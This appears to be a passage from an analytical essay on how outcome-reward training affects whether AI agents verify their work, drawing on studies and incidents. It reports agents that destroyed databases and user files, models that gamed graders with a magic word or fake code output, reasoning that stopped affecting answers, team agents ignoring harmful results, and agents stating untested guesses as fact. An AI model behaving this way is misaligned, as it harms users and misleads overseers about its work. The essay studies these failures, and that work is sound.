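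Telling people after each image whether they were right made the shift larger. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn that targets are rare. An accurate grader could have a similar effect on a reliable agent, since nearly every grade confirms that the work was fine. This change may be reasonable, since checks are worth less when errors are rarer.

Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one improved detection of rare targets. It added bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) reduced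 misses by falsely telling people they had missed cancers, but this too raised false alarms. Signing a pledge helped people search for letters but not for cancers.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 images with known targets into 250 ordinary ones. This improved detection of the ordinary targets without a significant increase in false alarms. When people had to look for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added images contained it. Developers who plant errors to keep agents checking may likewise need to make them resemble the real ones. Results from medical screening are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding such images was no better than having two people read each scan.

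### When the agent gets better

As an agent improves, some of its checks stop being worthwhile. If its error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the stakes at which the test breaks even rise from about 56 units to about 1,100, so the agent may be right to drop the test for ordinary edits. But it also has fewer failures from which to learn where the test is still needed.

Suppose 99% of training tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.05%, and 1% are hard, with an error rate of 9%. Suppose also that training deducts 0.01 from the reward each time the agent runs the same test. An agent that treats all tasks alike will learn to skip the test, even though the test is worth about eight times its penalty on the hard tasks.

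An agent can learn to treat the two kinds differently if it gets enough practice with both. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' main experiments, where switching was common, models learned to switch less often after one failure if a rule rarely changed and more often if it changed frequently. When switching was rare, most runs learned to switch for all nine rules or for none. A habit of skipping checks could plausibly spread from easy tasks to hard ones in the same way, though that experiment did not test checks.

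Human habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, found that how often disease appeared in one set of images and the feedback people received on that set affected their decisions in the next.

Developers can choose which tasks a trained agent sees next. In the puzzle experiments, only 1 of 10 runs learned the switch when the models saw 400 problems once each in very large groups, but all 10 did when the models saw the same problems eight times. Developers might similarly preserve a check by returning to tasks the agent has failed, provided that some new attempts still include the check. Failing to learn the switch at first also seemed to do little lasting damage. When the researchers resumed training in runs that had not learned it, 21 of 30 then did, compared with 9 of 10 that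 started afresh, a difference that could be due to chance.

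## When does skipping a check become dangerous?

An agent has learned a dangerous shortcut if skipping a check is right under the one-check rule with the figures from training, but wrong with the figures from real use. The training figures are the error rate on training tasks, the reward the agent loses by failing, and any deduction for running a check. The real figures are how often the agent gets users' tasks wrong, how much harm an error does, and how much time and money the check takes. If skipping is still right with the real figures, it is sensible.

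### Stakes that the reward leaves out

A pass-or-fail grader deducts one point for a failed task, whether the agent left a typo in a help page or deleted a database. Suppose training also deducts 0.01 points for each check. That treats a check as costing 1% of the harm from a failure, which is one cent if the typo does $1 of harm and $1,000 if losing the database does $100,000, even if the database check really costs $20 in computing and waiting. If the agent makes an error 1% of the time and a check catches 90% of errors, each check saves an average of 0.009 points, less than the 0.01 deducted, so the agent scores higher by skipping the check in both cases. But the database check would prevent an average of $900 in losses for $20.

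Agents have already caused losses of this kind. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only part of the data. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes a complaint by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, that an agent wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. These incidents show how much damage agents can cause, but not whether outcome rewards led to it.

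The stakes of skipping a check depend on what the agent's commands can affect as well as on what the user asked for, so the wording of a request can be a poor guide to them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that was asked only to renumber pages but also deleted a year of lecture notes.

A developer could make the grader deduct more for worse failures. But someone would have to estimate the harm for each training task, and dividing rewards by their spread within a group can cancel most of the difference between penalties.

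### Harder tasks and graders with blind spots

Users may also bring harder tasks than the agent met in training. Suppose its error rate is 0.5% in training and 5% in use, each uncaught error loses 100 units, and a test uses 1 unit and catches 90% of errors. The test is then worth 0.45 units in training and 4.5 in use, so an agent that rightly learned to skip it in training would be wrong to keep skipping it. Grading may get worse at the same time. Rad and colleagues expect tests of code to cover less as problems get harder, until passing them is almost no evidence that the code works.

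Even on familiar tasks, a check may protect against errors that the grader cannot detect. Suppose a grader tests only whether a website is up, and half of all bad edits leave the site up but corrupt its invoices. Preventing those errors adds nothing to the reward, so training undervalues a general test by half. A check that looks only for corrupted invoices never raises the reward, so any penalty for running it will tend to make the agent drop it.

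*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls it a false positive when a grader rewards wrong work and a false negative when it rejects right work. Rad and colleagues show that if these errors are random, training still drives out wrong answers, only more slowly, as long as the grader passes right work more often than wrong work. If it passes wrong work more often, wrong answers take over. But the errors in the website example are not random. Even if the grader's average accuracy is very high, it passes every edit that corrupts invoices, just as it passes every good edit, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid the harmful ones.

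In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of systematic grading errors. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to an otherwise perfect grader. Without those errors, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed this improvement. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

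Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the grader accepted near misses, nearly all wrong answers fell within its tolerance by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The model had learned to write something like Python code followed by an invented output, which looks like a check even though no program ran.

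The grader's initial error rate didn't predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This grader made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results. The experiments used small models, one arithmetic task and errors inserted by hand, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

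*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests that were weak from the start and found a milder problem. Overall performance on new problems stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. But close to half of the reward that the weak tests wrongly gave went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified without running anything. A developer who looked only at overall performance would probably have been satisfied with those tests.

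### Checks that matter after the next action

The one-check rule counts only how a check changes the agent's next action, but other people may use the result too. In the configuration example, a test that uses 1 unit isn't worth running when the stakes are 20. But suppose two colleagues are about to build on the same file, and each will run the test unless the agent has recorded a pass. If the agent tests now and records a pass, it saves them 2 units in total, which makes the test worthwhile.

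Checks also matter more before an action that nobody can undo. The stakes are usually higher, since an operator can reverse many bad edits in a few minutes but can't recover data once its only copy is deleted. Waiting also lets an agent use what it learns later, since it can still delete the data tomorrow. Agents can be wrong about what is reversible, as the partial backups in Antipov's report suggest, so it may be worth testing that a backup restores.

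### Why agents in teams check less

When several agents share a job, each may leave a check to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The other task was to build a news recommender that attracted many views while avoiding misinformation. The table gives the difference between teams and single agents in the share of sepsis cases caught and in the share of recommended articles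 that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

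To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the whole program on real data, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some coders noticed missed cases but left the problem to someone else, explained it away, or said nothing.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task, they accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

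The task put treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, and a missed case was fatal. Treating all 100 test patients instead of discharging them would add $350,000, or $12,500 for each of the 28 who had sepsis, which most people would pay to save a life. Catching fewer cases is not necessarily a mistake when the goals conflict, but a team that never runs the finished program can't know which compromise it has chosen. Running it takes relatively little effort, so these skips seem to fail the test.

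Outcome rewards may not be why agents skip checks. Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents learn to follow instructions closely, and that staying within an assigned module is often sensible. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to edit any file. The specification alone hardly changed how often teams tested, but it seemed to make them more cautious.

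### When somebody exploits unchecked work

The calculations so far assume that the error rate is the same whether or not the agent checks. That assumption is wrong if somebody can profit from unchecked work, for example by hiding malicious code in a software package that agents install. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts deciding whether to stay home because it may rain with deciding whether to speed when police may be patrolling. Unlike the weather, police and drivers respond to each other. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather.

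An inspection game describes such a conflict. The version below follows *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), with figures chosen for the package example. Inspection uses 1 unit and always finds malicious code.

| | Agent inspects | Agent installs without inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plants code | Attacker −30, users −1 | Attacker +10, users −100 |
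| Attacker does nothing | Attacker 0, users −1 | Attacker 0, users 0 |

If the agent inspects fewer than 25% of packages, attacks are profitable and become more common. If fewer than 1% of packages are malicious, inspecting uses more resources than it saves and becomes rarer. The game is in equilibrium when the agent inspects 25% of packages and 1% are malicious, because neither side then gains by changing.

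Learners who copy whatever has recently worked better don't settle there. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations for very large populations, the attack and inspection rates cycle. When attacks become rare, inspection declines, attacks return, and inspection recovers. Their equation for the inspection rate has the same form as the policy-gradient update for a check, so an agent that developers repeatedly retrain on outcomes could plausibly cycle in a similar way.

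The operator can do better by committing to an inspection rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves, for a related game with a limited number of inspections, that an inspector who can commit to a random plan deters the other side from cheating as long as inspections remain. In the package example, if the operator inspects a random 26% of packages, an attacker would lose an expected 0.4 units per attack, so a rational attacker who knows the rate stops. Users then lose 0.26 units per package, compared with 1 unit at the equilibrium.

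But the log would then contain thousands of inspections and no attacks. With an observed error rate of zero, inspection would have no value under the one-check rule, and any training penalty on inspection would tend to remove it. When an adversary may be involved, the test has to use the error rate that would follow if the agent stopped checking.

This simple game leaves out a lot. Attackers may not know how often an agent inspects, and Bianco objects in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) that the game should have players meet repeatedly. Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of finite populations suggest that the danger can be greater than the equilibrium implies. When inspectors were very scarce and crime was initially rare, everyone eventually became a criminal. Inspection had apparently died out before crime spread, and it couldn't return because players could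 only copy strategies still in use.

### Does scale make skipping dangerous?

If skipping a check is right in a single task, it is still right when agents repeat that task a million times, because the expected losses and the savings grow in proportion. With a 2% error rate and 20 units at stake in each edit, testing a million edits would prevent 360,000 units of loss but use 1,000,000, so skipping is still right. Repetition does increase the total loss from a wrong decision.

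Whether a check is worth running can depend on whether errors occur together. Suppose 1,000 services each receive a similar edit. If errors are independent, about 20 services fail and the loss is about 400 units. If all the edits contain the same error or none do, there is a 2% chance that every service fails, and the average loss is still 400 units. But in this second case, one test can protect all the services. It uses 1 unit and prevents an average loss of 360, although testing each edit separately would still be wasteful.

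Skipping checks is even more dangerous when losses grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose engineers can repair 50 services promptly, and each further failure does 200 units of harm because its users have to wait. Independent errors almost never cause more than 50 failures, so the average loss stays at 400 units. A shared error causes a loss of 191,000 units, so if its probability is 2%, the average loss is 3,820. Even running all 1,000 tests would then be worthwhile, because they would prevent an average loss of 3,438 units.

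Copies of one model tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents using the same model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

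*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These figures probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because an event nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a similar error. Still, an agent that asks another model to review its work should expect less protection than two independent checks would give.

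Insurers worry about the same combination. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a shared failure. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario in which a severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses, and wider losses could reach trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses cut back on AI. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows how losses could grow faster than the number of failures.

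### Too much checking harms users too

If developers made agents check everything to avoid these dangers, users would have to pay for the checks, wait for the results and deal with false alarms. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a coding agent that used a verifier to choose among five candidate actions at every step. The agent solved 76.0% of tasks, compared with 75.5% without the verifier, at 2.32 times the total cost. Even if that half-point gain is real, it justifies the extra cost only when a solved task is worth more than about 260 times what an attempt without the verifier costs.

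*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 4,644 runs. The runs with the most redundant verification made 2.5 times as many tool calls and took three times as long as runs with none, but did not succeed more often. Agents may check more on difficult tasks, which would hide some of the benefit of checking. But asking agents to be as certain as possible also led them to make more tool calls after they had succeeded, and did not improve results.

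### A typo, a migration and a drug dose

The figures below are illustrative. Each check catches 90% of errors, and training again deducts 0.01 for a check.

| Task and check | Error rate | Real stakes | Cost of check | Average loss prevented | Gain in training score before deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo in a help page; run the full test suite | 1% | $1 | $0.50 | $0.009 | 0.009 |
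| Migrate a live database; confirm the target and restore a backup | 1% | $100,000 | $20 | $900 | 0.009 |
| Give a nurse a drug dose; look it up in the hospital's reference | 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $1 | $1,800 | 0.0018 |

The agent scores higher in training if it skips all three checks. With the real figures, only the typo check is worth skipping. The agent should still look at the list of files it has changed, which takes almost no effort and might have revealed the deleted lecture notes.

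Skipping the check on the migration is rational only if the agent makes an error less than once in 4,500 attempts. By the rule of three, it would take about 13,500 migrations without an error to establish that. The exact figures therefore make little difference to whether the agent should check, unless the data are worthless or easy to recreate.

The dose lookup has by far the lowest score in training because dose errors are the rarest. It is still worth doing even if it raises false alarms. If the reference wrongly flags 5% of correct doses and each flag leads to a $20 call to a pharmacist, the average cost rises only from $1 to about $2. An emergency might justify skipping the lookup, however. If waiting for it raises the patient's chance of equally serious harm by half a percentage point, the expected harm from the delay is $5,000, and the agent should give the dose at once and say that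 it has not looked it up.

A pharmacist who independently reviews every dose and catches 99% of errors would reduce the value of the lookup to $18, which is still more than it costs. If the pharmacist approves doses on the assumption that the agent has already looked them up, the lookup is worth the full $1,800.

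## What happens to checking in training experiments?

In theory, outcome training should remove any check that lowers the training score overall. In experiments, however, training made some models better at checking, left one testing first however large the penalty for testing, and led others to stop gathering evidence a little too soon. Most of these studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the agents companies now deploy.

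### An agent that always tests first

Ding and colleagues came closest to testing the theory directly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, three tasks: finding a prize in one of three boxes, answering trivia questions with an optional search, and reading a data file. A right answer earned a reward of 1, multiplied by a discount for each penalized step the model took. They trained the model only on file reading and relied on prompts for the other two.

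In the file-reading task, the agent has to answer a question about a table stored as plain text. It doesn't know which of three characters separates the columns, which of two quotation marks the file uses, or whether to skip the first line. The file name gives hints. For example, a name containing "tsv" makes tabs more likely. The agent can run a test that reveals one of these settings, or run code using its best guesses and try again if the code fails.

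Whether an agent should test first depends on how much each test and each code run reduces its reward. The best guess about each of the three settings is right about 67% of the time, so all three guesses are right about 30% of the time. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.75, and an agent whose first attempt fails runs all three tests before trying again. If running code reduces the reward half as much as a test does (multiplying it by 0.87), running the code first earns 0.48 on average, compared with 0.37 for testing everything first. If running code reduces the reward as much as four tests do (multiplying it by 0.32), testing first is slightly better, at 0.13 against 0.12.

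Ding and colleagues varied the discounts over this range. After training, the agent still ran at least one test before its first code on every task, whatever the discounts. They also trained a version that received estimated probabilities for each setting from a tiny separate model, which had learned to predict them from file names.

| Agent | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Right answers | Reward |
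|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Training cut the number of tests by about a fifth while accuracy rose, so the agent probably hadn't needed most of the tests it dropped. But training didn't teach the agent when to skip testing altogether. The agent didn't adjust its checking to risk or price, and it tended to check too much.

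One likely reason is that the untrained agent never ran code first either, so training had no skipping to reinforce. Rare checks are hard to learn elsewhere for the same reason. The agent with probabilities sometimes ran code first even before training, so training could reinforce skipping.

The probabilities helped most where testing first was the wrong policy. They raised the trained agent's reward by 0.022 when the penalty for running code was half the penalty for a test, and by 0.012 when the two penalties were equal. They made no significant difference when the penalty for running code was two or four times the penalty for a test.

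The agent earned less reward with poor estimates than with none. Its reward was 0.259 without estimates, 0.251 when Ding and colleagues scrambled 40% of the estimates, and 0.203 when the estimates were confidently wrong. Ding and colleagues nevertheless say that noisy estimates still help.

### When the agent knows the probabilities

The box task is a variant of Weitzman's search problem. Exactly one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box or verify one first, but verifying multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor *γ*. Ding and colleagues measured how often the model's actions matched a reference policy.

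| Model | Agreement with reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The paper describes the reference policy in two ways that don't always agree. According to the main text, the agent should commit only when the likeliest box's probability exceeds *γ*. The algorithm in the appendix instead compares two values, where *q* is the probability of the likeliest box and V is the value of continuing if that box turns out to be empty:

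- commit now: *q*
- verify first: *γ* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × V)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and *γ* is 0.6. If the likeliest box is empty, the other two are equally likely to hold the prize. Guessing between them is worth 0.5, but verifying one shows where the prize is whatever the result, so it is worth 0.6, and V is 0.6. Verifying the likeliest box first is then worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. Committing at once is worth 0.5, so the agent should commit, although it would verify under the rule in the text.

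The rule in the text is exact only when two boxes remain, because that is the only case in which finding one box empty shows where the prize is. With more boxes, the rule overstates the value of verifying, so following it can lead to too many checks but never too few. Ding and colleagues scored the model against the algorithm, which is optimal for three boxes, so the 94% measures agreement with an optimal policy.

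Without the probabilities, no one could have followed the optimal policy reliably, so the increase from 23% to 94% doesn't mean that the model was reasoning badly before. Comparing the two versions that had the probabilities is more informative. Agreement was 94% with reasoning on but only 20% with it off, so the model could do the calculation only by working through it. In one example with reasoning off, it opened the least likely box first.

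In the trivia task, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. It answered 23% of questions correctly without a search and 58% when it always searched. Searching is worthwhile when the chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by the discount, exceeds the chance of being right without searching. The discounts ranged from 0.1 to 0.65, so always searching earned a reward of 0.213, less than the 0.226 for never searching. When the model chose whether to search, it earned 0.283.

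The model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues cut this gap to 3 points by rescaling the confidence to fit past results, but giving the model the corrected figures raised its reward only to 0.293. The model had apparently been using a rough but workable rule, answering when it could produce a plausible name and searching otherwise.

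### When training improves checks

The best-known case of training that increased checking is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from early 2025. As the model trained, its answers grew longer and it began to re-examine its steps, although nobody had trained it on examples of doing so. The training algorithm, GRPO, has a bias towards long wrong answers that may explain some of the extra length. But DeepSeek didn't penalize length, so a check that sometimes corrected an answer could only help.

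Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, measured the quality of such checks. They first fine-tuned models on a few thousand mathematics solutions in which a check follows each attempt. If the check finds an error, the model tries again, and otherwise it stops. They then trained the models further with either an outcome reward, which depended only on whether the last answer was right, or a process reward, which scored every attempt and every check. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

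| Training | Checks with the right verdict | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 61.6% | 66.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Outcome reward added | 66.5% | 70.1% | 13.6% | 1.0% |
| Process reward added | 74.6% | 64.8% | 12.2% | 1.5% |

The model's checks improved by every measure under the outcome reward, even though that reward never scored them. The process reward led to more correct verdicts than the outcome reward but slightly fewer caught errors. This may be because most of the model's answers were right, so it could get more reward by approving answers more readily. The outcome reward gave it no such incentive, because approving a wrong answer led to failure. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was nearly the same, at 62.4% with the outcome reward and 62.0% with the process reward.

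Outcome training also changed how many attempts Llama-3.1-8B made per problem. Attempts fell from 3.3 to 2.2 on the easiest problems and rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on the hardest. The reward didn't penalize extra attempts, so the drop on easy problems probably came from fewer false alarms. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already made more attempts on harder problems, and its behavior changed little.

These models had little opportunity to skip, because fine-tuning had taught them to check every attempt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the quality of checks than about whether a model will choose to run them. The gains in error detection didn't carry over to other subjects. On a test of general knowledge, the share of wrong answers that the mathematics model flagged fell from 75% to 72% after outcome training, and on a test of logic it fell from 32% to 29%.

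### When judging is the whole task

A model has even less reason to skip checks if its task is to judge someone else's work. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to review solutions to mathematics problems. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on that final verdict.

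Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first wrong step from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The improvement depended on reasoning. A related model gained 13.9 points in the first pass through the data when it reasoned first, but only 0.7 when it had to give the labels immediately.

Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning reveals about which steps are right:

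information about the steps ≥ (uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step's correctness were known)

Suppose half the solutions are wrong and the model can't tell which without reasoning, so the first term is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right almost determines whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the last term were 0.5 bits, the bound would fall to 0.03 bits.

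Agents' tasks are more like the second case. An agent can fail because it left out a necessary action, even if every step it took was reasonable. When Fan and colleagues trained models to judge agents' work, the best model's success rate at locating the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

The bound also vanishes when errors are rare. If 2% of solutions are wrong, a model that approves everything has a 2% error rate, and the first two terms are equal at 0.14 bits. The model's verdicts are accurate even though it hasn't examined any steps. It could earn only slightly more reward by finding the bad solutions.

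Even when errors are common, a model may learn a shortcut to the right verdict instead of finding the errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at final verdicts, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early in training and then declined. A version that had previously learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Both versions had the same reward, so the difference evidently came from what they could do before this training.

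### Reasoning that no longer affects the answer

A model trained on outcomes can also write out reasoning that it doesn't use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much its answer depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at different points and tracking how the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

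After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning was less useful to the second model in 17. In 18 tasks, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference by the end of training. For example, a model asked to mirror and crop a grid of numbers gave more right answers after training, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. If a model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning, rereading that reasoning can't change the answer, so it doesn't work as a check.

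This may often be harmless. Yu and colleagues found that on tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about 5 percentage points better than the model that reasoned. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned did 18 points better. So training discarded reasoning mostly where the model didn't need it.

But a further experiment suggests that outcome training also discarded reasoning that could have become useful. On eight tasks where the reasoning had stopped mattering, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked explanations from a stronger model. With the larger sets of explanations, outcome training then raised accuracy to 50–63%, compared with about 30% without any. Some of the gain may have come from learning the stronger model's strategies. Still, the reasoning became useful once the model learned to do it properly, which outcome training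 alone had not taught it to do.

### Giving up on the best option

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of information gathering. Its models played a game with five slot machines, each with a different average payout. Trying an unfamiliar machine is like running a check, because the player may give up some reward now for information that improves later choices. Unlike a check, each try also pays out.

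Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the game's rewards raised its average payout per turn from 0.79 to 1.01 over 300 turns. The trained model picked the best machine 80% of the time, up from 63%. But in 4.7% of games, it never returned to the best machine after turn 150, a failure that did not occur before training.

The title overstates the problem. Chen and colleagues tested each model on 64 games, so 4.7% is three games. UCB, a standard algorithm for the problem, also abandoned the best machine in three games. The trained model had a much higher average than the untrained one but somewhat less protection against rare bad games, and most people would probably accept that trade.

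A version trained to imitate UCB did give up too easily. For each machine, UCB adds a bonus to the average payout so far, and picks the machine with the highest total:

bonus = 0.5 × √(log(turns so far) / times this machine was tried)

The bonus for a neglected machine grows as the game continues, so UCB eventually tries it again. For a machine it has tried twice, the bonus is 0.70 at turn 50 and 0.84 at turn 300. The trained model usually wrote a different formula, which replaced the number of turns with one plus the number of times it had tried that machine. After two tries, the bonus then stays at 0.37 however long the game lasts, so the model may never retry a machine that starts badly.

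This is the hot stove effect expressed as a formula. The model abandoned the best machine in 9.4% of games, twice as often as UCB, but its average reward was slightly higher (1.05 against 1.04), so a developer who looked only at average reward would have preferred it.

### Paying agents to search, or charging them

Searching can check an agent's belief against a source, although it often supplies a fact the agent never had. Studies of search agents are useful here because they directly vary the penalty or reward for searching. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tests both on a model that answers questions about images. With the 10% penalty from *MMSearch-R1* (2025), the agent became "tool-shy" and searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge. When every tool call earned a bonus, it searched nearly 100% of the time, whether it needed to or not.

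The penalty is meant to make a model rely on its own knowledge first, but it is the same however many searches the model makes. A model that had already searched once would therefore have no incentive to limit further searches, and one that was fairly sure of its answer might skip the single search that would have corrected it.

Penalizing searches can also work well. In *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) rewarded a model for right answers and penalized it for searching. On questions that require several linked facts, its answers were 7.6% more accurate than those of earlier methods for efficient search. Its searches also matched the gaps in its knowledge well enough that Gul and colleagues could treat a request to search as a sign that it didn't know the answer. The different results could come from the questions, the models or the penalties.

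*SAAS* (2026) proposes a search penalty that depends on the question. It penalizes every search on questions the model can answer unaided, but only searches beyond the minimum on questions that require searching. It applies no penalty when the need to search is unclear. It also penalizes searches only when the answer is fully correct, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid searching before it has learned to search well.

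Encouraging models to search indiscriminately can do harm beyond the time and money the searches take. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested existing models with and without search. Search made them 24.0% more accurate on questions that had answers, but 12.8% worse at declining questions that had none. Models often searched repeatedly for something that didn't exist, then answered anyway.

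### What predicts the direction?

The most obvious influence is how much checking reduces the reward. In the earlier image-question experiments, outcome training made agents search more when searching carried no penalty and much less when it reduced the reward. But the file reader kept testing even when the reward was heavily discounted, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how much an agent checks.

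What the model did before training seems to matter just as much. Yu and colleagues found that tasks in which the model's answers initially depended on its reasoning tended to stay that way (a correlation of 0.40). The clarity of the reasoning, measured by how useful it was to the second model, was even more persistent (0.62). The file reader never learned to skip tests that it had always run, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took a shortcut that a version with better reasoning habits avoided. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by watching how an agent checks its work before training.

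The error rate determines how much a check can increase reward, and it was high in nearly all these experiments. Guessing the file settings failed about 70% of the time, and the trivia model was wrong on 77% of questions when it didn't search. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B still got about half of a standard set of mathematics problems wrong. A check that catches even some of these errors can produce a net gain under almost any reward, so it isn't surprising that checking often survived or improved.

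Theory predicts that a reliable agent can learn to stop checking when each check carries a small penalty, but none of these experiments trained such an agent. Researchers could adapt the file-reading task to do so by making file names predict each setting correctly 99.3% of the time, so that guessing would fail on only about 2% of files. They would also have to make wrong settings produce plausible wrong answers instead of visible failures, and start with an agent that checks only some of the time. They could then vary the penalty, train with and without dividing by the spread of rewards, and see whether the agent stops checking under the conditions the formula predicts.

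## How often do deployed agents skip checks, and is the reward to blame?

A skipped check leaves no entry in an agent's log, so reviewers usually notice it only when the agent has stated a guess as fact or reported a test it never ran. Studies of deployed agents therefore mostly count overclaiming. They miss skips that the agent disclosed, and probably most of the harmless ones.

### A guess about a language setting

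Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a long report on its testing of the model, describes five failures from its researchers' everyday work with it. They come from problems flagged by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. Two are tagged "Cheap verification skipped", which Anthropic defines as stating an easy-to-check guess as fact. Anthropic published the examples as evidence that the model could not yet replace its researchers, so it had reason to pick clear failures. It does not report how many sessions had a skipped check, so the examples cannot be used to calculate a rate.

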